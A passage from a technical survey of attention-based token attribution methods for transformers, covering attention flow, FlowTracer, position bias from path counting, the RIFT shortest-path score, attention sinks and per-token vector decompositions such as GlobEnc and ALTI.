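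The guarantees also apply only to the flow game. A comma with a heavy attention weight but a tiny transferred vector, as in the earlier example, gets a high flow even though removing it may hardly change the prediction. If the payoff were instead the logit of the predicted word, the comma would get a share near zero, and a token that lowered that logit would get a negative share, which is impossible for a flow. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers have built many different games from the same model and that the resulting Shapley values differ greatly, so uniqueness within one game does not justify choosing that game.

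### Generalized Attention Flow

Changing the capacities is one way to tie the flow to a prediction. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) offers three choices, each averaged over the heads of a layer. The first is the attention weight. The second is the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, with negative values set to zero. The third, called AGF, multiplies the weight by its gradient before setting negative values to zero, much as gradient-weighted rollout does. None of the three includes a term for the residual connection, so a token's information can stay at its own position only through that position's attention to itself.

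They also replace the separate calculations with a single one. An extra source node connects to every position in the last layer, an extra sink connects to every input token, and a token's score is the amount of flow that passes through it. The maximum total flow can usually be divided among the tokens in more than one way, so the scores are usually not unique. Separate calculations avoid this problem.

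In the three-token example, if we start from the last position alone and let the flow end at any input token, the maximum total flow is 1. One maximum flow sends 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6 to the three tokens, and another sends 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. Both obey every capacity, but the first token appears less important than the last in one and more important in the other. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found the same problem in practice. When they built the graph with its edges reversed, the solver returned different scores for every sentence they tried.

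Their remedy is a logarithmic barrier, a standard tool in optimisation. Instead of maximising the total flow $F(f)$, they minimise

$$-F(f) - \mu \sum_{e} \bigl[\log f_e + \log (c_e - f_e)\bigr],$$

where $\mu$ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as an edge becomes empty or full, so the solution keeps every edge somewhere in between. The penalty is also strictly convex, which means that only one flow minimises the expression. As $\mu$ shrinks, the total approaches the true maximum. In the example with two competing tokens, the barrier divides the 0.5 equally between them, as fairness requires.

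Azarkhalili and Libbrecht then prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. The barrier makes the flow unique, but the theorem holds by construction because, as in the game of Metzger and colleagues, the payoff of a group is the sum of its members' amounts in one fixed flow.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared their methods with eleven others on texts that BERT models had classified. For each method, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger average fall indicates a better method.

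| Dataset | Rollout | Flow with attention weights | AGF | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

Flow with plain attention weights beat rollout on four of the five datasets, but the best existing method beat it on all five. Most of AGF's strength therefore comes from the gradients. AGF's lead over the best existing method was large on IMDB and tiny on Amazon and AG News. It lost on Yelp. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attributed this to slang and typing errors but didn't test the explanation. When they instead measured how much masking reduced the classifiers' accuracy, AGF was best or tied for best on only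 SST-2 and IMDB.

AGF took 2.3 seconds on one short sentence, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.7 seconds for integrated gradients, a common method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The gap between AGF and rollout widens for longer sentences because the optimisation problem grows with the number of edges.

### FlowTracer: using flow to assign credit in training

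Flow scores have a practical use in reinforcement learning. When a language model learns to solve mathematics problems, an automatic checker typically marks only the final answer, although the model may have written thousands of tokens to reach it. GRPO, a common training method, samples several responses to each question and makes the better ones more likely, giving every token in a response equal credit. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowTracer, a method that gives more credit to the tokens that connect the question to the answer.

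FlowTracer runs the model's finished response through the model once more and averages the attention weights over all heads in the middle third of the layers. This gives a graph with one node per token, rather than one per token per layer. An edge runs from each token $i$ to every later token $k$, and its weight $W_{ik}$ is the average attention from $k$ to $i$. Because averaging merges the layers, a path in this graph need not follow their order and can have more steps than the model has layers.

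Many tokens attract attention from text that has no bearing on the answer. To discount them, FlowTracer works backwards from the answer and computes for each token a reach $h$, which is 1 at the end point and otherwise

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\, h(k).$$

It then replaces each edge weight with $W'_{ik} = W_{ik}\,h(k)/h(i)$. The new weights leaving a token sum to one, so flow is conserved. It divides one unit of flow equally among the question's tokens and passes this flow forward along the new weights.

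For example, suppose two intermediate tokens each attend to a question token with weight 0.5, and the answer attends to the first with weight 0.6 and the second with weight 0.2. Their reaches are 0.6 and 0.2, and the question token's reach is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The first intermediate token receives 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the flow, and the second receives 25%.

This method resembles a rollout restricted to paths that reach the answer. Despite its name, it does not compute a maximum flow, because its edges have no capacity limits and each node divides its flow in proportion to the weights. For the same reason, it takes little compute, and the extra step added between 2.1% and 4.5% to the training time.

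The 40% of tokens with the highest flow then count 1.5 times as much in the training update. Dong and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models this way and measured accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. They also compared FlowTracer with a simpler rule that gives the extra weight to the tokens with the highest attention scores.

| Model and context length | GRPO | Highest attention | FlowTracer |
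|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1K tokens | 37.1% | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, 8K tokens | 44.8% | 47.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1K tokens | 39.4% | 41.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K tokens | 50.3% | 50.9% | 52.5% |

FlowTracer beat GRPO by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the simpler rule achieved between a quarter and two thirds of that gain. The largest improvement was on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from four given ones, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 63.2%, compared with 60.4% for the simpler rule. The gains depend on the settings. When the extra credit was raised from 1.5 to 2, the smaller model's average at 1K tokens fell to 33.3%, below plain GRPO. The published comparisons of settings use the same mathematics benchmarks as the main results, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

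Dong and colleagues also tested the scores on school-level mathematics problems by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens in a response and letting the model write the rest again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the highest flow, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens, and 14.9% when they blocked the tokens with the lowest flow. This is good evidence that the ranking identifies tokens that the model uses.

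Many of those tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated symbols, while ordinary nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Giving extra credit only to high-flow delimiters raised the smaller model's average at 1K tokens to 38.8%, most of the way to the full method's 39.4%. Dong and colleagues suggest that such tokens collect information from the preceding text and pass it on. If so, a high score marks a position that information passes through, and the words that supplied the information may be elsewhere.

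## Why summing over all paths favours early tokens in decoders

Because of the causal mask, a path through a decoder's layered graph can only stay at the same position or move to a later one. An early token therefore has many more paths to the last position than a late token does. Rollout adds up all of these paths, and attention flow uses as many as the capacities allow, so both tend to give early tokens high scores regardless of their content.

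### Counting the paths

A path from a source token $s$ to the answer position $t$ takes one step per layer. In a model with $L$ layers, we can choose the position after each of the first $L-1$ layers, as long as the positions never decrease and stay between $s$ and $t$. The number of ways to do this is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}.$$

In the three-token example with two layers, this gives three paths from the first token, two from the second and one from the third. In the IOI sentence, there are 1.35 million paths from "Mary" but only 12 from "drink", the word just before the final "to". The gap widens with depth and distance. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer position has 28 paths to it, while a token at a distance of 100 has roughly $3 \times 10^{27}$.

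*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, if we freeze the attention weights and treat layer normalisation as a fixed rescaling, the sensitivity of the final vector to an input token is at most a constant times the sum of the weighted paths between them. The last token has only one path, which stays at the last position through every layer. An early token has many paths and so could have a large influence, but the result is only an upper limit and doesn't guarantee this.

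### What happens when every edge has the same weight

To separate the effect of the graph's shape from that of its weights, Jin and colleagues gave every edge the same weight $c$ and worked out the scores. Besides rollout and flow, they considered two scores that treat the graph as an electrical circuit in which each edge weight is a conductance, so an edge of weight 0.1 has a resistance of 10.

The first score uses effective resistance, the resistance of the whole network between two nodes. It equals the smallest value of $\sum_e f_e^2/c_e$ when one unit of flow passes from source to answer, where $f_e$ is the flow on edge $e$. Splitting the flow among parallel paths lowers this sum, just as adding a parallel wire lowers the resistance of a circuit. The token's score is one divided by the effective resistance. The other score, RIFT, uses only the path with the lowest resistance.

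| Score | Value for equal weights | Growth with distance from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | $c^L N(s,t)$ | polynomial, of degree $L-1$ |
| Attention flow | $c\,(t-s+1)$ | linear |
| 1 / effective resistance | between $c\,(t-s+1)/L$ and $c\,(t-s+1)$ | between two linear limits |
| RIFT | $c/L$ | none |

The rollout result follows from the path count, because every path has the same product, $c^L$. For flow, $t-s+1$ edges lead from the source to positions that can still reach the answer, so the flow cannot exceed their total capacity. It reaches this limit when we send $c$ units to each of those positions in the first layer, leave them there, and move them to the answer in the last layer. These routes share no edges if the model has at least two layers.

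Dividing one unit of flow equally among the same routes gives the lower bound on the effective-resistance score. For RIFT, every path has $L$ edges with resistance $1/c$ each, so all tokens get the same score. With 28 layers, a token 100 positions back scores about 50 times as high as the previous token under flow and $10^{26}$ times as high under rollout.

Lee (2025) suggested in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that earlier tokens have lower effective resistance to the end of a sequence, but noted that the existing theory did not cover causal graphs. Jin and colleagues make the idea precise by letting flow move only in the causal direction.

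### What changes when attention weights sum to one

Giving every connection the same weight is unrealistic because each row of an attention matrix must sum to one, so later positions spread their attention over more tokens. The bias towards early tokens remains even with this constraint. Suppose a model has no residual connections and each of four tokens attends equally to itself and every earlier token. The first token's share of the last position is 25% after one layer, 52% after two and 72% after three, because after the first layer every position the last token attends to already contains information from the first token.

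Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the exact profile for this kind of uniform attention. In a long prompt, let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length. After $H$ layers without residual connections, the density of influence on the last position is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

The first tenth of the prompt gets 10% of the weight with one layer, 33% with two and 80% with four. Adding residual connections keeps more of the weight on the last token, but rollout's equal split between attention and residual doesn't stop weight from shifting to early tokens in a deep model. With 28 layers, the first tenth still gets more than 99.9%.

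Real attention is not uniform, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the product of causal attention matrices approaches the first token exponentially fast as layers are added, if there are no residual connections and the model's weights stay within certain limits. A preference for nearby tokens can delay this. For example, ALiBi, a method of encoding position, subtracts a penalty $m$ from the attention score for each token of distance. Up to constant factors, Wu and colleagues found that a token $x$ positions back then has a cumulative weight of

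$$\binom{T+x}{x} e^{-mx},$$

where $T$ is one less than the number of layers. The first factor is the path count again, and the second is the penalty. Their product peaks about $T/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With 28 layers, that is 42 positions for a penalty of 0.5 and 257 for a penalty of 0.1, and adding layers moves the peak further back.

The problem is more direct in attention flow, where earlier tokens have a higher limit on their flow. Flow from token $s$ can reach the answer's node in the last layer only through positions $s$ to $t$, so it cannot exceed the sum of the last-layer weights on those positions. Suppose the adjusted weights of the last of five tokens are 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.6. The limits for the five tokens are then 1, 0.8, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.6. The limit always rises towards the start of the prompt because softmax weights are always positive.

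In one of the models that Jin and colleagues tested, the flow equalled this limit exactly. The flow scores therefore depended only on the last layer's attention and necessarily ranked the tokens from first to last.

### Scoring a token by its best path

RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers) avoids rewarding tokens for having more paths. It uses the same adjusted attention weights as rollout and flow, but adds the resistances along each path and scores a token by one divided by the smallest total. Finding that total is a shortest-path problem, with resistance in place of length.

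There is no need to list the paths. Let $B_\ell(j)$ be the lowest resistance from position $j$ after layer $\ell$ to the answer. At the top layer, it is zero for the answer position and infinite for every other position. The algorithm then works down through the layers:

$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\left[\frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i)\right],$$

where $c_\ell(i,j)$ is the weight of the edge from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $\ell$. Each step tries every position that could read $j$ and adds the cost of that edge to the best remaining path, which the algorithm has already found. One pass scores every token, and for $n$ tokens it takes on the order of $Ln^2$ operations.

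In the three-token example, the last position reads positions 1, 2 and 3 in the second layer with weights of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6. The resistances from the middle of the graph to the answer are therefore 20, 2.86 and 1.67. For the first token, the total resistances of the paths through these positions are 1 + 20 = 21, 3.33 + 2.86 = 6.19 and 10 + 1.67 = 11.67. The path through position 2 has the lowest resistance and gives a score of 1/6.19, or 0.16. The other two tokens score 0.23 and 0.30.

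| Token | Rollout | Attention flow | 1 / effective resistance | RIFT | Widest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The three scores that combine paths rank the second token first, while RIFT and the widest path rank the last token first. The widest path is found by scoring each path by its smallest weight and keeping the path with the highest score. The same algorithm finds it if we take the smaller of two values instead of adding them, and the maximum instead of the minimum.

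Another option is to multiply the weights along each path and keep the largest product. Jin and colleagues credit this approach to *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data* (Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke, 2023), which applied it to models that take tables as input. RIFT penalises a very weak edge more than this method does. A path with weights 0.1 and 0.1 has the same product as one with weights 0.01 and 1, but their resistances are 20 and 101, so RIFT favours the first path.

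### The RIFT experiments

Jin and colleagues tested the scores on three Qwen3 models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and a 4-billion-parameter one) and on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Most of the prompts were artificial retrieval tasks with a one-letter answer. In the single-hop task, records such as "river: M" are scattered among unrelated prose, and the model must give the value of one key. In the two-hop task, the key maps to a word, which maps to the letter. In the third task, each key appears twice with different values, and the model must give the first. The remaining prompts were SQuAD questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a single word from the paragraph.

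For each prompt, they chose 12 tokens and replaced them one at a time with a random token of the same kind. In the artificial tasks, they measured the change in the difference between the logit of the right letter and that of a letter that never appeared as a value. For SQuAD, they measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. They replaced every token twice, with different random tokens, and averaged the sizes of the two changes. This average was the label that each score had to predict.

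The team had expected effective resistance to work, but found on a first set of prompts that the best path did much better. To avoid testing this finding on the data that had suggested it, they froze the code and the success criteria, then tested the methods on 576 new prompts in nine datasets of 64. In every dataset, RIFT had to beat three baselines, namely rollout, attention flow and token distance, which scores tokens by how close they are to the answer. It won all 27 comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.88 in average Spearman correlation.

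RIFT's correlation with the labels ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, while no baseline exceeded 0.37 on any dataset.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Token distance | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-hop | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First value | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

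Token distance did well on the two-hop task because those prompts placed the records just before the question. Elsewhere, the effects of replacing tokens had little to do with position.

The labels are noisy because the effect of replacing a token depends on the replacement. Two replacements of the same token gave rankings that correlated at 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's predictions correlated with the effects of a single replacement at 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% as well as the other replacement did. These percentages are high partly because a single replacement is noisy. Jin and colleagues estimated that a perfect score could reach a correlation of about 0.86 to 0.91 with the averaged labels.

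Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the relevant part of the prompt. In the artificial tasks, a score that only marked which tokens belonged to the relevant records would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. RIFT did better on SQuAD, where it beat a similar score that marked the answer and question words. It ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts, while each baseline did so in at most 13 of the 64 prompts for either model.

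The position bias was as strong as expected from the path count. Attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. In Llama, its correlation with closeness to the answer was between −0.67 and −0.55, so content had some effect there. Across all datasets, the same correlation ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 for rollout and from −0.96 to −0.89 for effective resistance.

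Rollout's bias towards early tokens grew with depth. When Jin and colleagues built the graph from only the first two layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, rollout favoured late tokens, with a correlation of 0.59. With all 28 layers, it favoured early tokens, with a correlation of −0.66, compared with 0.14 for RIFT.

For the token that held the answer, the best path had a single jump in at least 94% of prompts in every dataset. It stayed at that token's position for several layers, jumped to the answer position, and stayed there. Staying at a position adds between 1 and 2 units of resistance per layer, while a jump adds 20 if the attention weight is 0.1 and 200 if it is 0.01. The score therefore depends mainly on how strongly the answer position attends to the token in one layer.

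Using the largest attention weight from the answer position came close to RIFT for the Qwen3 base model but trailed it by up to 0.20 elsewhere. Of the alternatives, the widest path came closest to RIFT, tying with it in four datasets and trailing by 0.04 to 0.06 in the other five. These comparisons came after the planned tests, so the evidence for choosing RIFT over the widest path is weaker than the evidence for choosing either over rollout.

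The study's scope is narrow. No prompt was longer than 307 tokens, 448 of the 576 were artificial, and every answer was a single token. For SQuAD, Jin and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly. Relevant tokens were overrepresented among the 12, which makes it easier to reach a high correlation by separating relevant from irrelevant text. When Jin and colleagues replaced the labels with gradient-based ones, which measure sensitivity to tiny changes, RIFT led in most of the artificial datasets, but rollout matched or beat it in two.

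In a separate study, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) also found that rollout did badly in decoders. They put a story passage before a science passage and asked a question that only the science passage answered. They scored ten methods by the attribution on relevant tokens in the science passage minus the attribution on the story. Rollout came last on all four models, with scores of −0.52 to −0.39, which fits a bias towards the start, but four other methods also had negative scores. The best score was 5.10, although the published definition of the measure does not allow values above 1, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gaps.

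### Position bias in the models themselves

A score's bias towards certain positions is a fault only if the model doesn't share it. Language models tend to use information at the start and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Chowdhury found a similar U-shape in the gradients of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, which were high for the first tokens and the last one, and a trained version kept the same general shape. Rollout may therefore reflect a real bias in the model.

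In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how sensitive the predicted token's probability was to each input embedding and averaged the results by position over many prompts. They then compared this profile with rollout's using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the weight has to move to turn one profile into the other, here as a fraction of the prompt's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the distance was 0.60 for standard rollout and 0.62 for rollout without the residual connection. Standard rollout therefore puts far too much weight on the start of the prompt, even as a description of the model's average bias.

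Most of the error came from rollout's equal split between attention and residual. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced it with a share $\lambda$ for attention, measured separately in each layer:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{new}} \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn} \rVert - \lVert X_{\text{old}} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X_{\text{new}} \rVert},$$

where $X_{\text{old}}$ and $X_{\text{new}}$ are the residual stream before and after the attention block, and $\text{Attn}$ is what the block adds. If the stream has length 10 and attention adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the new length is 10.05 and $\lambda$ is about 0.05. Over 28 such layers, the path that bypasses all attention has a weight of about 0.22, compared with four billionths under an equal split. *Pay Attention to What Matters* (2024) makes the same criticism of rollout and also corrects it by using the lengths of the vectors.

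With the measured shares, the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.09. This is strong evidence that rollout can describe how position affects a model on average, but it does not show that rollout can explain a single prediction. Averaging over many texts removes most of the effect of content, and for the models that use ALiBi, Herasimchyk and colleagues deliberately removed content from the attention weights. An auditor who wants to know which retrieved fact a model used needs the information about content that this procedure discards. Jin and colleagues tested only the equal split, so rollout with measured shares might do better on their prompts.

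### Correcting the scores for position

Along with their warning about decoders, Abnar and Zuidema suggested normalising the scores by the receptive field, the set of positions that a token can attend to. They gave no formula. Metzger and colleagues proposed one for attention flow, with the aim that every token should get the same score if all capacities are equal. For a source at position $m$, a prediction at position $n$ and a sequence of $O$ tokens, they divide the flow by

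$$1 + (O - (n-m)) - m.$$

The two $m$ terms cancel, leaving $1 + O - n$. As printed, the formula therefore divides every token's flow by the same number and cannot change the ranking. For a prediction at position 8 of a ten-token sequence, that number is 3, although with equal capacities $c$ the first token's flow would be $7c$ and the seventh token's only $c$. Metzger and colleagues still found that the first token contributed most in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations.

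The equal-weights result suggests dividing the flow by $t-s+1$ instead. In the three-token example, this changes the scores from 0.45, 0.65 and 0.6 to 0.15, 0.325 and 0.6, which ranks the last token highest, as RIFT does. But the correction replaces a bias towards the start with one towards the end. With real attention, no flow can exceed 1, so after the division a token 99 positions back can score at most 0.01, while the last token always scores at least 0.5 if attention weights are never negative and the residual takes half of each row.

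Dividing rollout by the number of paths would be even more extreme, because it would divide a distant token's score by $10^{27}$ or more. A better baseline might be the rollout of a model with uniform attention, or an average over many prompts. No baseline could repair flow when it equals the running total of the last layer's weights, because that total contains no information about the earlier layers. Jin and colleagues showed that the standard versions of rollout and flow fail, but they did not test any normalised versions, so some methods that sum over paths may still work.

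### Why one path might be enough

There is no proof that the best path should predict a token's influence. It seems odd that keeping one path works better than summing over all of them, because with frozen attention that sum is a token's exact effect on the final vector. Jin and colleagues suggest that models carry content along a few strong paths, and that the many weak paths from early tokens add up to little more than a position effect. This fits earlier findings that a few attention heads do most of the copying and retrieval.

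How rollout adds paths may also be part of the explanation. In the model, each path applies its own sequence of OV maps, so the vectors from two paths can point in different directions or cancel out. Rollout replaces these vectors with positive numbers, which cannot cancel. RIFT makes the same replacement but does not sum over paths, so the errors cannot build up through summation.

RIFT ignores how many strong paths a token has to the answer, so a token with ten equally strong paths gets the same score as a token with only one path of that strength. This limitation matters little when the task is to look up one fact and copy it. It could matter much more when a model builds its answer gradually from several parts of a long text. The single-token answers in these experiments did not require the model to do that.

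## Replacing attention weights with measured contributions

Rollout, attention flow and RIFT all put attention weights on the edges of the layered graph, but a large weight can transfer very little if the token's vector is small after the OV map. Other methods put measured contributions on the edges instead. Most of them keep rollout's matrix multiplication and change only the matrices.

### Large weights on small vectors

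The best-known example is SEP, a token that marks the end of each text segment in BERT. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through BERT-base. For each head, they compared the attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that the head delivered. SEP, CLS, full stops and commas received very large weights, but the vectors from them were generally short.

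Heads tended to attend to SEP most when its vector after the OV map was shortest, so the attention weight and the vector's length offset each other. The Spearman correlation between the two was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank, while the attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

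Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for the older idea that attention to SEP is a "no-op". Softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to one, even when no token is useful to that head. The head can put this weight on a token with a tiny vector while barely changing the residual stream.

Something similar happens in decoders with attention sinks, which are tokens that many heads attend to heavily although they carry little content. The sink is usually the first token, which every position can read. Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.95, and no other token's vector is longer than 5. The other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.05, so together they contribute a vector of length 0.25 at most. For the head to add nothing, the sink's contribution has to cancel that vector, so the sink's own vector can be no longer than 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. *A Unifying View of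 Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that in the limiting case, where all the weight is on the sink, only a zero vector leaves the residual stream unchanged.

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured the first token's value vector in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Its median length was 5% to 30% of the typical value vector length in the same head. The paper measured length before applying the output matrix, so the ratio after the full OV map may differ. The vector also pointed slightly away from the other tokens' value vectors, with a median cosine similarity of −0.1 to −0.2.

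Why these vectors shrink is still an open question, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) attributes the shrinkage to a feedback loop in training, in which attention to the sink pushes its vector towards zero and the small vector attracts more attention. Neither the sink nor the small vector appeared in a small model that used ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one.

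Papers also disagree about whether sinks transfer anything that matters. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head of two models hardly reduced performance. However, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that the sink's small vector acts as a shared bias that attention adds at every position. Rotating the heads' outputs towards this vector improved the performance of models that combine text with other media. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output. It is therefore safer to measure what each token contributes than to ignore the first token.

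### One vector for each source token

With frozen attention, the output of an attention block is a sum over heads and source tokens, so we can regroup it by token. The vector that position $i$ gets from token $j$ is

$$u_{ij} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h_{OV} + \delta_{ij}\, x_i,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The last term assigns the residual connection to the position's own token. Adding up $u_{ij}$ over all $j$ gives the residual stream after the block, apart from constant bias terms that belong to no token. This also avoids averaging attention weights over heads, as rollout does. The heads' vectors are added as vectors, so two heads that write in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the model.

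BERT applies LayerNorm after adding the residual, so the sum still has to pass through one more step. Writing $u_i$ for the sum, $m$ for the mean of a vector's entries and $s$ for their standard deviation, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(u_i) = \frac{u_i - m(u_i)}{s(u_i)} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and multiplying by $\gamma$ is linear too. Only the division by $s(u_i)$ is a problem, since the standard deviation depends on all the tokens together. If we hold it at the value from the actual forward pass, each token gets its own piece:

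$$z_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij} - m(u_{ij})}{s(u_i)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(u_i) = \sum_j z_{ij} + \beta.$$

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) derived this decomposition in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* and pointed out that it involves no approximation, so the pieces add up exactly to the block's output.

A token's piece does not necessarily show how the output would change if that token were removed. Suppose two tokens supply (3, 0, −3) and (−1, 0, 1), with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Their sum is (2, 0, −2), with a standard deviation of 1.63, so the pieces are (1.84, 0, −1.84) and (−0.61, 0, 0.61), and the output is (1.22, 0, −1.22). If we remove the second token and normalise again, the standard deviation becomes 2.45 and the output is still (1.22, 0, −1.22), even though the second token's piece was half the size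 of the output.

The decomposition is simpler in GPT-2 and Llama, which normalise before the attention block instead of after it. They normalise each source vector separately, so its divisor does not depend on any other token. We only need to replace $x_j$ in the OV term with its normalised version, and the resulting vectors $u_{ij}$ are the final terms of the decomposition.

Kobayashi and colleagues used these pieces to measure how much each attention block mixes in from other tokens. They added up the pieces from all other tokens, took the length of the result, and divided it by that length plus the length of the token's own piece. The table gives the average mixing ratio over Wikipedia text and the figures from simpler calculations.

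| What the calculation uses | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vectors from attention | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and an equal residual share, as in rollout | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vectors from attention and the residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same vectors after LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

By this measure, rollout overstates mixing by a factor of about 2.6 in BERT and 3 in RoBERTa, and the error compounds over the layers. With a mixing ratio of 18.8% in all twelve layers, the path that stays at one position has a weight of 8%. Rollout gives the same path about 0.02%, if each token's attention to itself is ignored. The ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, so no fixed split would suit every token.

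Vectors can contain a lot of context even when the ratio in one layer is low. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) object in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that, from the second layer on, the residual connection carries forward a vector that already mixes information from several tokens. Multiplying the matrices across layers accounts for this, but reading them one at a time does not.

### Three scoring rules

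Rollout needs one number for each pair of tokens, so the next step is to reduce each vector to a score. Suppose three tokens supply the vectors $z_1 = (3, 1)$, $z_2 = (1, 0)$ and $z_3 = (-1, 1)$, which add up to $y = (3, 2)$. Three rules for scoring these vectors give the tokens quite different shares.

| Vector | Length | ALTI | Value zeroing, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = (3, 1)$ | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
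| $z_2 = (1, 0)$ | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| $z_3 = (-1, 1)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 |

**Length.** The simplest rule, which both papers by Kobayashi and colleagues use, scores a token by the length (the L2 norm) of its vector. Here the lengths are 3.16, 1 and 1.41, and dividing by their total gives the shares in the table. The third token gets a larger share than the second, although the third token's vector points slightly away from the sum.

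*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended this rule to the whole encoder layer and combined the layers by rollout. It added the second LayerNorm, which follows the MLP. Because the MLP is non-linear, its output does not split into one piece per token, so *GlobEnc* omitted the MLP except for its effect on the LayerNorm's divisor.

Their tests showed that the lengths can depend heavily on which parts of the layer are included. On a BERT model that classifies film reviews, they compared the scores with gradient × input, which multiplies each input embedding by the gradient of the correct class's score. The Spearman correlation was 0.73 with the residual but no LayerNorm. Adding the first LayerNorm reduced it to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. In BERT, a few entries of each LayerNorm's scale $\gamma$ are outliers, and the outliers in one LayerNorm tend to counteract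 those in the other. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that the effects of the two LayerNorms partly cancel, so including only one distorts the lengths. Since the reference was another attribution method, the test gives little evidence about which score is faithful to the model.

**Closeness to the sum.** ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) scores each vector by how close it comes to the whole output. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had two reasons for abandoning lengths. A length ignores direction, and the transformed vectors point in quite varied directions, especially in the early layers. A length also squares each entry, so a few entries with extreme values can dominate it. They therefore used the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the entries:

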